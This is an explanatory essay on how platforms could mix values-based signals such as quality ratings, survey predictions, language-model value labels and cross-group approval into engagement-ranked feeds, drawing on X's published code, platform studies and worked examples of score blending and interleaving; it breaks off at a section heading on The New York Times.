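# Mixing a values-based signal into an engagement-optimized system

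## How an engagement-ranked feed works and where a second signal can enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts on a social network, videos, songs, news stories or products in a shop. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommenders from search, where the user types a query, and from content removal, which takes out ineligible items before the recommender chooses among the rest.

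Most large social platforms rank their feeds chiefly by predicted engagement, which covers user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. The platform estimates how likely a user is to take each action on an item and puts the items with the best estimates at the top. A values-based signal scores an item on its quality, or on some value the operator has stated, rather than on predicted engagement. Many platforms already let such a signal influence the feed while keeping engagement as the main objective. The signal's effect depends partly on how much weight it gets and partly on where it enters the system.

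### From a request to a finished feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" timeline, so outsiders can study how it works more closely than they can with most feeds. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of that code through four stages: candidate sourcing, ranking, filtering and mixing.

When a user opens the timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, a step called candidate generation. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from strangers' accounts, and the system finds them by merging about 35 sources, many of which rely on models of people's interests and interactions. Hard-coded filters then drop duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A post that isn't in the remaining pool cannot be ranked, however well it would have scored.

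A second signal can enter even this early. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives an example from Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and uses the predictions to fetch more candidate videos that match each person's interests.

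Next, a machine-learning model estimates the probability of each kind of engagement for each candidate. X's default model in the 2025 code, Navi, makes 15 estimates per post from information about the post, its author and the viewer. Running a full model over thousands of candidates takes a lot of computation, so some companies split the work into two passes. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper on an industrial recommender, describes a "pre-rank" pass that scores every candidate from a small set of features, and a "fine-rank" pass that uses the full set to score only the remaining candidates and set the final order. In the paper, one model is trained to do retrieval and both passes, but the pre-rank pass still uses fewer features. A quality term in the final score cannot restore a post that the pre-rank pass has removed.

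The system now has to turn many predictions into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, and the result is the ranking score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform puts on that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the version X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Counting only those three actions, an invented post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 4% chance of a repost and a 20% chance of a like scores 0.27 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.41. A second post that almost nobody would answer (0.5%) but that people would readily repost (10%) and like (50%) scores about 0.42, so it ranks just above the first. Because the score is a sum, enough of one reaction can always make up for the lack of another, at a rate set by the weights, which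 here make one reply worth 27 likes.

X later changed that rate. It released its code again in January 2026 and published weights for it that August. X still added the weighted terms together but cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights had stayed the same, the first invented post would drop to 0.24 and the second only to about 0.38. The effect may be much smaller on real posts. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranker on tweets about the 2024 US election, applied the 2026 weights, and got almost the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.995.

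Li and Gao separate the formula's predictions of how a user will react, which a model can make well or badly, from its weights, which reflect the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees usually set the weights manually, based on experiments, user surveys and their own sense of what is right. The paper also reproduces a formula from leaked TikTok documents that has the same shape as X's and includes expected playing time as a term. Platforms can choose weights badly. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like, and internal evidence tied the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

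Some terms in an engagement formula account for disapproval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that Twitter's 2023 formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", so users could teach the system what they did not want.

A term that predicts no action at all fits into the same sum. The online marketplace Shopee provides a plain example. Its production score, which *OneRank* (2026) prints in full, is

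s = a · (click probability × purchase probability × price) + b · (click probability × advertising value) + c · relevance

The term with coefficient a represents expected sales, and the term with b represents advertising revenue. The term with c represents relevance, or how well the item fits what the shopper was looking for. A quality score could enter a feed in the same way, though relevance to a search is hardly a moral value. Meta did something similar on Reels. It uses predicted survey answers both to find candidate videos and in the final scoring formula, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and lowers the scores of those with low predicted interest.

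After the sum, adjustments called re-ranking can still change the order. By default, X's 2025 code multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and the score of a reply by another 0.75, so a stranger's reply keeps 0.5625 of its original score. Another multiplier increases the variety of authors in the feed. A multiplier based on quality could be added here. X also has optional filters at this stage that remove posts its language model, Grok, has labeled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. In the last step, called mixing, the system combines the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and account suggestions, at fixed positions. The placement of these modules does not depend on the posts' ranking score, and a hand-picked article could be inserted the same way.

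Published code shows where a signal can enter much more clearly than how strongly it acts. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 release default to zero and that the Grok layer defaults to off. X sets the real values when the system runs and did not include them in the release.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Companies that run platforms mostly want retention, meaning that people keep coming back. They measure it by sessions or by the number of people active each day or month. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account of how engagement and retention relate. It grew out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Several of those platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. These users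 spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep returning.

Published figures also show people using chronological and semi-chronological feeds less, though they measure time and views more than return visits. A Facebook test of a semi-chronological feed cut time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In experiments around the 2020 US election, a similar change cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over about three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

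These experiments show that a tuned, personalized feed holds people better than a simple one. They do not show that engagement alone holds people better than engagement combined with another signal, because the comparison group in each case had the full production feed, which contained many terms besides predicted engagement. The "chronological" feeds also usually kept some quality filters. The experiments measured only viewers, so they leave out how a different ranking would affect the people who make the posts.

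Even if retention is the aim, a feed can't easily rank posts by it, because retention is measured per person over months and the feed has to choose between posts now. Clicks and likes arrive within seconds and in enormous numbers, and each one is tied to a particular post. Stray and colleagues note that current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes. Even finding the weights on clicks, likes and comments that would maximize retention is an unsolved statistical problem, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Experiments to find them would have to be large, long and numerous. Past data are plentiful but hard to interpret, because people who comment a lot differ from others in ways unrelated to the feed.

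Engagement serves as a stand-in for retention, and some kinds predict it better than others. In 2012, YouTube moved from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short run, but retention rose in the long run. Workshop participants saw a similar pattern elsewhere, with actions that take effort or intent, like writing a long comment or saving a post, tending to matter more for retention than quick ones.

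This arrangement arguably serves users too. Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organizers, told Tech Policy Press in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it. That is a fair defense of retention, but it applies to engagement only when the two move together, and the YouTube case shows that they don't always. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* observes that more clicks and views this month or quarter benefit companies that depend on advertising, and that these companies reward product teams for short-term gains. However, Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that leadership would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small increase in retention, even while individual teams pursue short-term engagement targets.

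### Four levels of objective

"The platform maximizes engagement" is ambiguous if teams and their leaders can aim at different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can be said to maximize something.

| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A total that a team or the whole company tries to move | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
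| Holdout goal | A team target over 6 to 12 months, which the company checks against a holdout, a group of users who did not get the new features | Change in views, daily active users or quality |
| Launch test | An experiment of one or two weeks that informs the decision to release a change | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking score | The formula that sorts items in each request | Predicted click, predicted quality |

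A signal can be present at one of these levels and absent at another. On Reels, the ranking score includes a prediction of how viewers would answer a survey about the video, but Meta reports the success of this change first of all as a gain in its top-level retention metric, which measures whether viewers come back.

Companies commonly report engagement gains from experiments on live users. For example, *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's new feed ranker raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments or reshares by 3.52% over the previous model. Neither figure measures whether members found the posts worth reading. If a company put a quality term in its score but judged new models only by numbers like these, a model that lowered quality could pass as easily as one that raised it. A company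 may also adopt a top-level quality goal but leave the ranking formula unchanged. The goal then affects the feed only if somebody blocks or approves changes because of it.

Public arguments about engagement often conflate team goals, company forecasts and the ranking score. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told jurors in February 2026 that Meta had once set goals for time spent, and that he later decided teams should not have them. The opposing lawyer presented as a contradiction internal "milestones" under which the average user's daily time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for whether people find the platform valuable. The documents may contradict his testimony, though a company can stop giving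 its teams a time-spent goal and still forecast time spent for the whole business. Neither the testimony nor the milestones show whether predicted viewing time has a weight in the ranking score.

### Five posts and three places

A small invented example helps compare ways of adding a signal. Suppose a feed has three places and five candidate posts. E is each post's ranking score from engagement alone, scaled so that the top post has 1.0. Q is the post's quality from 0 to 1, according to some values-based signal.

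| Post | Engagement E | Quality Q |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| P2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| P3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| P5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Ranking by engagement alone picks P1, P2 and P3, whose engagement scores total 2.7 and quality scores total 0.8. It leaves out P4 and P5, the two posts with the highest quality scores. The example deliberately pairs high engagement with low quality because many of the workshop's participants had found a negative relationship between the two on their own platforms, though not everywhere. These simple totals ignore that people pay more attention to the top of a feed than to the bottom.

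Interleaving reserves one or more of the three places for curated items and fills the rest by ranking score, so it acts at the mixing stage. Score blending changes the ranking score itself, either by adding Q multiplied by a weight (the quality weight, λ) or by multiplying the score by a factor. It acts when the system computes the score or just afterward. Constrained optimization selects the set of three posts with the most engagement from the sets whose quality meets a fixed minimum. In this example, it acts at re-ranking, where the system can evaluate the list as a whole.

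## What a values-based signal measures

Each post in the five-post example came with a quality score, but a real platform has to decide what the score measures and then produce it for millions of items. To count as a values-based signal, the score must not itself be a prediction of engagement. This rules out the chance that a user will share a post, but not the chance that the user would call the post worth their time. The second estimate counts even if the model behind it uses past clicks and shares, because the definition depends on what is being estimated, not on the input data.

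Some scores, such as a toxicity or spam score, are the same for every viewer. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "quality metric" only for these. They treat survey answers separately, since two people can answer differently about the same post. Both fit the definition of a values-based signal.

A user control, such as "mute", "block" or "see less like this", directly changes what one person sees. It is an instruction, although a platform can pool many people's instructions into a score. Facebook, for example, used dismissals of posts to train a model that predicts dislike. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3%. But on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than "follow", and some of them report or block posts to push those posts down for everybody else.

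A values-based signal moves eligible items up or down in the ranking, while content removal keeps items from appearing. A platform can use one classifier for both, for example by removing posts that score above a nudity threshold and demoting those just below it.

### Ratings by experts and trained raters

News is easiest to score by publisher. NewsGuard rates news sources for reliability, and a feed can apply a site's rating to every link to that site. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, used these ratings to measure quality in a study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Of the 38 people who passed the initial screening, 34 showed a gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with. The analysis covers 20 of them. When the researchers asked these participants to build a feed for an invented person,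 the results were higher in quality than a feed designed to maximize engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. The sample is very small, though, and it is easier to choose high-quality news for someone else than to read it oneself.

A publisher's rating applies equally to every article on its site, so a false article on a good site scores higher than a careful one on a poor site. Posts without links get no score. Facebook has also scored websites by how much organic traffic they receive and how central they are in the network of links between sites. These measures don't need a panel of experts, but they probably favor established sites over new ones.

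Trained raters score individual items by written guidelines, as Google's paid raters do for search. They can label only a small sample, so platforms train classifiers to extend their judgments to everything else. YouTube uses a classifier to predict which videos a rater would call "sensationalistic tabloid content". A classifier can copy the raters badly, and the raters themselves may not judge as users would. For example, whether a message is harassment can depend on the history between two people, which a rater who sees only the message does not know.

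### Answers to surveys

An item-level survey asks some users about one item, and the platform uses their answers to predict everyone else's, as Meta does on Reels. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper already used such surveys. Platforms can show the question to a random sample of users, so a small group of very active users affects the answers less than it affects clicks or reports.

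Few people answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video service that shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click, so the service gets less than one response per 10,000 views. The people who respond may also differ from those who don't. Meta weights its Reels survey answers to correct for this, but weighting can correct only for differences that the company has recorded.

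Predictions of the answers are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it could do better in certain cases. A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers, so they are a poor guide to any single post but more useful across many posts. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, actual answers for the tenth of posts with the highest predictions will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject (between pictures of cats and political posts, for instance) and by user. Predictions can therefore be less accurate for the posts that matter most than the overall correlation suggests.

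Guessing from behavior is not obviously better. Meta compared its earlier rules of thumb for identifying viewers' interests with survey answers and found that the rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of the videos they marked as matching a viewer's interests did not match.

Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Several workshop participants had often seen answers change significantly when a survey asked whether a post would anger other people instead of whether it angered the respondent, or whether it was good for the world instead of whether the respondent liked it. Nearly everyone picks 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, a problem YouTube addressed by making most of the options positive, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

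Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can exploit this sensitivity by trying out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question to support demotions, because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. The answers in such a case are real, but the company picked the question for the result it gives.

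### Labels from language models

A large language model can score every post for almost any quality that someone can describe, but it is hard to know what a correct score would be. For *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from X for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The people who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" all agreed that it expressed concern for everyone's welfare and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

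The researchers measured agreement by how similarly two sets of ratings ordered the 19 values for a post, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training on the ratings | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
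| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

For the last row, each person first answered 25 calibration questions about how strongly particular posts expressed particular values. The figures are low partly because most values are absent from most posts, so a small change in one rating can reorder many values. They are better for comparing methods than for judging any single method. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better without special training. But a better model can't give a post one label that suits everybody if people read the post differently. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

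### Approval across opposing groups

Bridging signals favor items that people from opposing groups both approve of. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter used a similar idea for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for other people's posts. It prioritized notes that won support from both sides of whatever most divided people over a particular tweet. The company's researchers found that these notes scored higher for both helpfulness and correcting false information.

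This signal is built from engagement, but it fits the definition because it estimates how broad an item's approval is rather than what the next viewer will do. It can't score a new post until people on both sides have reacted to it, and it can give a high score to a false claim that both sides agree with. Someone also has to choose which division counts, and a post that Democrats and Republicans both like may still split people by religion or age.

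### Whether engaging posts score worse

Adding a values-based signal changes little where posts with high predicted engagement also have high quality scores. On Twitter, the two differed mainly on political tweets. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 806 users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest from accounts they followed, then asked whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they rated the ranked ones 0.18 lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24.

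The researchers then re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility fell mainly because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. There may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote, since each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement.

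Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 about their values and used a language model to label the values in posts from the accounts those users followed. People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. X's algorithm tended to promote the posts that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.150 between people's values and the values it amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

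How well engagement reflects people's values seems to depend on the type of engagement. Likes and reposts tended to go to posts that fit people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published 2023 formula gave one reply the weight of 27 likes. That weighting would explain the mismatch if people often reply to argue and the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and nobody has tested the explanation experimentally.

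According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". Bier said X had since given the reply prediction a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that's right, a platform can reduce the conflict between engagement and values by changing the weights on its engagement predictions, without adding a new signal.

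Platforms' own data can mislead about the relationship between quality and engagement, because a feed that already ranks by both distorts the correlation among the posts people see. Suppose nine posts cover every combination of low, medium and high engagement with low, medium and high quality, scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Across all nine, the correlation is zero. A feed that adds the two scores and shows the top three will pick the post that is high on both and the two that are high on one and medium on the other. Among those three, the correlation is −0.5. A post with medium engagement needed high quality to get in, and a post with medium quality needed high engagement, so the selection creates a trade-off that doesn't exist in the full set.

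Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking. In the 2020 election experiments, moving people to a chronological feed raised views of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the normal feeds also contained quality terms, and the chronological feeds may have been worse because they lacked them, so the results don't show that engagement ranking favors trustworthy sources. A cleaner estimate would need quality scores for all candidate posts, including those nobody saw. Some workshop participants who had found a negative relationship between engagement and quality on their platforms said it was stronger for political and health content and for posts that spread through long chains of shares.

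### Ranking a feed by 19 values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a ranking from Schwartz's 19 values and let users set the weights. GPT-4o gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for every value, with 0 meaning that the post does not support the value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A post's score is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying each label by its weight and adding up the results:

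score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

A user might set caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, and leave the rest at 0. A post rated 4 for caring and 0 for everything else then scores 4. A post rated 3 for caring, 6 for achievement and 3 for power scores 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. A post rated 6 for achievement alone also scores 3. Tied posts stay in the order X had given them.

Ties must be common when a user cares about only one value. A single value with a weight of 1 allows only seven different scores, and the system sorted roughly 270 posts in the first experiment, so X's engagement ranking still determined much of the order. That ranking also determined which posts were included, since they all came from the user's "For You" feed.

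The labels were reasonably accurate. On the 0-to-6 scale, they differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from it by 1.07. This is consistent with the low correlation for GPT-4o in the table above, because labels can be close to the average rating and still put the values in the wrong order for a particular person.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized it about 90% of the time when it was ranked by caring, but only 47% of the time when it was ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

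In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 61.5% of the time. After that first drop, recognition did not fall significantly as people changed more sliders. The comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and the planned test for a steady decline with each added slider found no significant effect. The drop still makes sense, because each value has less influence on the order when more are added, and a post can rank high for any of several reasons. Both experiments tested whether people could tell the new feed apart, not whether they preferred it.

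The order of posts in the feeds people made was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it covers only posts that X's ranking had already selected. The relationship might be quite different across everything X could have shown.

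### Borderline signals

Meta's question on Reels, "How well does this video match your interests?", is a hard case for the definition of a values-based signal. Meta asks users for a judgment rather than inferring one from what they watch, so the answer is not engagement in the usual sense. It reflects the value that people should get what they consider relevant, though this is a thin value. The predicted answer therefore fits the definition, and it can correct for videos that people watch without caring about them. There is no reason to expect it to reduce misinformation, because a false rumor can match someone's interests.

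In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) worked with Twitter and treated value as a hidden variable. They estimated the probability that a user valued a tweet from everything the user did with it. To tie the estimate to value, they assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a tweet almost certainly didn't value it. From this and some further assumptions, they inferred that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. Their estimate fits the definition of a values-based signal because it estimates value rather than the user's next action. But what "value" means in the model depends largely on the choice of the "See less often" button.

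A values-based signal can measure bad values as well as good ones, and the same software can rank by either. A government could score posts for patriotism, and a platform's owner could score them for agreement with the owner's politics. If they say openly what the score measures, it is a values-based signal, just as a score for kindness is. If the owner calls the score "quality" but it measures loyalty, the signal is mislabeled, and users have little chance of finding out. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the danger that platforms or governments could use their method to force values on a population.

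### Whose values

Even well-meant signals reflect someone's judgment about what makes a source reliable, which question to ask, or which 19 values to list. The main objection to curation is that a platform imposes this judgment on people who never agreed to it. A platform's central decisions can also fail the people they are supposed to protect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minority groups reported that platforms had mistaken posts calling out racism for hate speech. They also cite research finding that some people want to see the misinformation their relatives are reading so they can discuss it with them.

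One reply is that engagement ranking isn't neutral either. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Experiments on Meta's platforms found no such political effects, so the result may be particular to X. It still shows that a feed can shift people's opinions without anyone adding a quality term, but it gives no reason to trust the values of whoever adds one.

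Letting users choose the weights answers the objection more directly, but most people won't choose. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. The company therefore decides for many of its users when it picks the default. People who do choose may also shut out people unlike them. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of values on X, told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a real danger. Milli and colleagues' re-sorted Twitter feed, which had fewer posts from the other side, is consistent with that concern.

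Using approval across opposing groups keeps one person or one side from making the decision alone. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the X study see promise in the related idea of algorithms that promote posts expressing values both sides share. This still favors agreement over dissent, which is itself a value, and it could disadvantage a minority with a justified but unpopular complaint.

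Platforms can also combine users' choices with a modest rule of their own. In a second version of their feed, Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted and broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side. This version greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers had to decide that hostility was bad, but their judgment affected the order only when the user had expressed no preference between two tweets.

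## Interleaving curated items into the feed

Interleaving is the simplest of the three methods because it reserves some places in the feed for curated items and leaves the ranking score unchanged. It also needs far fewer quality judgments. A list of a few dozen reliable news outlets is enough to start, whereas changing the ranking score requires a quality score for every candidate.

### From a curated pool to a finished feed

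The operator first builds a pool of eligible items. Most of the argument about whose values a feed promotes is about the rules for choosing and balancing these items. For the experiment in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) picked 39 news outlets that the rating firm Ad Fontes Media had scored above 40 for reliability and between −18 and 18 for political bias. They used only videos from the previous 48 hours. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel.

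The next step is to choose items from the pool for each user. Yu and colleagues sampled at random, which treats everyone alike but fills many places with items the user will ignore. In *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024), Askari, Chhabra and colleagues matched items to users' interests in a Twitter experiment that used automated replies rather than reserved places. Someone who tweeted about baseball got a link to the sports section of a reliable newspaper. A platform would probably match by predicted engagement, since it already has the predictions. Engagement would then influence which curated items users see. If the pool contained both a budget report and a celebrity interview from the same outlet, users would mostly get the interview. A narrower pool would reduce this effect.

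The operator also sets the share of places reserved for curated items and their positions in the feed. A fixed share, such as two places in forty, is easy to explain and check, but it gives the same share of curated news to someone who reads news all day and someone who never does. A system can instead learn the share. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri et al., 2025) describes a Spotify system that learns what mix of content types to show on the Home page in different contexts. It increased engagement, particularly with under-represented types such as podcasts. If a similar system learned the share of curated news from engagement alone, it would presumably cut the share for people who ignore news, so guaranteeing them some curated news would require a minimum share.

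The operator also needs a rule for duplicates. If a curated item has already earned a place by its ranking score, the operator can count it toward the reserved share or move on to the next item in the pool. Under the first option, users whose feeds already contain enough curated items get nothing extra. The rule also needs to cover other kinds of repetition, since several outlets may report the same event and a user may have seen an item on an earlier visit.

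Finally, the operator decides how to handle users' responses to curated items, because the recommender trains on logs of such responses. An item placed high in the feed gets some clicks because of its position, and a model that doesn't account for position may overestimate the user's interest. If the user scrolls past a curated news item, the model may infer that the user dislikes news and show less of it in the rest of the feed. The operator can leave these responses out of the training data, include them with a label that marks the item as inserted, or treat them like any others. Leaving them out confines the intervention to the reserved positions, while including them can lead the model to show more or less similar content elsewhere in the feed.

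### A testing method with the same name

Engineers also use "interleaving" for a way of comparing two rankers. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains the common version, team-draft interleaving, in which the rankers take turns adding listings to a shared list. Suppose the current ranker orders five listings a, b, c, d, e and a new one orders them b, c, a, f, g. A coin flip gives the current ranker the first pick. It takes a, and the new ranker takes b. Both rankers now have c as their top remaining listing, so c joins the list without being assigned to either ranker. The current ranker then takes d and the new one takes f. The user sees a, b, c, d, f and doesn't know that two rankers were involved. If the user books f, the new ranker gets the credit.

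Because each user compares both rankers at once, Airbnb needs about a fiftieth of the traffic of an ordinary experiment with two separate groups. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that interleaving can misstate the difference in click rates between two rankers, though Zhang and colleagues say the theoretical weak cases they know of have caused no problems in production.

Team-draft interleaving compares two ranked lists and ends once one of them has won. It doesn't itself add values to a feed, since both lists could come from rankers that optimize only for engagement. A platform could use it to test a feed that reserves places for curated items against one that doesn't, but if clicks decide the winner, the feed with reserved places will tend to lose.

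### Reserved places and attention

In the five-post example, reserving the third place for the best-quality post replaces P3 with P4. The feed becomes P1, P2, P4. Total engagement falls from 2.7 to 2.5 and total quality rises from 0.8 to 1.2, so the operator gives up about 7% of the engagement score for 50% more quality. (A minimum on total quality can select the same three posts, if no other set that reaches the minimum has as much engagement.)

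These totals treat all three places as equal. Suppose instead that the second place gets half as much attention as the first and the third place gets a quarter. Multiplying each score by the attention its place gets changes the result considerably:

| Order | E | Q | E weighted by attention | Q weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.650 | 0.375 |
| P1, P2, P4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.600 | 0.475 |
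| P4, P1, P2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.325 | 1.025 |

With P4 in third place, weighted quality rises by 27% rather than 50%. Moving P4 to the top almost triples weighted quality compared with the original feed, but reduces weighted engagement by a fifth. An operator's promise that a third of the feed will be curated therefore guarantees very little unless it also specifies where the curated items will appear.

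The attention weights in the table are invented, but real position effects are large. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked them to choose one to three posts to read. They rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, although participants rarely named position as a reason. Position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made a post seemed. Placing a curated item high in the feed therefore apparently gets it noticed without making it seem more credible.

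The drop may be steeper when people scroll on their own time. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, run a feed on the social network Bluesky that shows users what the people they follow post about research papers. A user is four times as likely to like a post that appears first as one that never gets above fifth place. The feed is chronological, so the difference doesn't come from an algorithm ranking posts by predicted likes, but the top posts are newer, which could account for part of it.

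The position of curated items in a feed may matter more than their number. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 users, each simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini, a series of 40-post feeds made from real tweets. The control feeds contained very little news.

| Change to the feed | News engagements per feed |
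|---|---|
| None | 0.027 |
| Two news posts at random places | 0.227 |
| Four news posts at random places | 0.363 |
| Two news posts in first and third place | 1.618 |

Doubling the number of posts raised engagement by 60%, while moving two posts to the top raised it sevenfold. The sevenfold figure is almost certainly too high for people. In the control feeds, 70% of the simulated users' engagement went to the first three positions. These simulated users were language models, which read the whole feed as one long text and are known to favor some parts of a long text over others, whereas people lose interest as they scroll. Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect, but its direction fits the human evidence.

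### Guaranteed exposure at The New York Times

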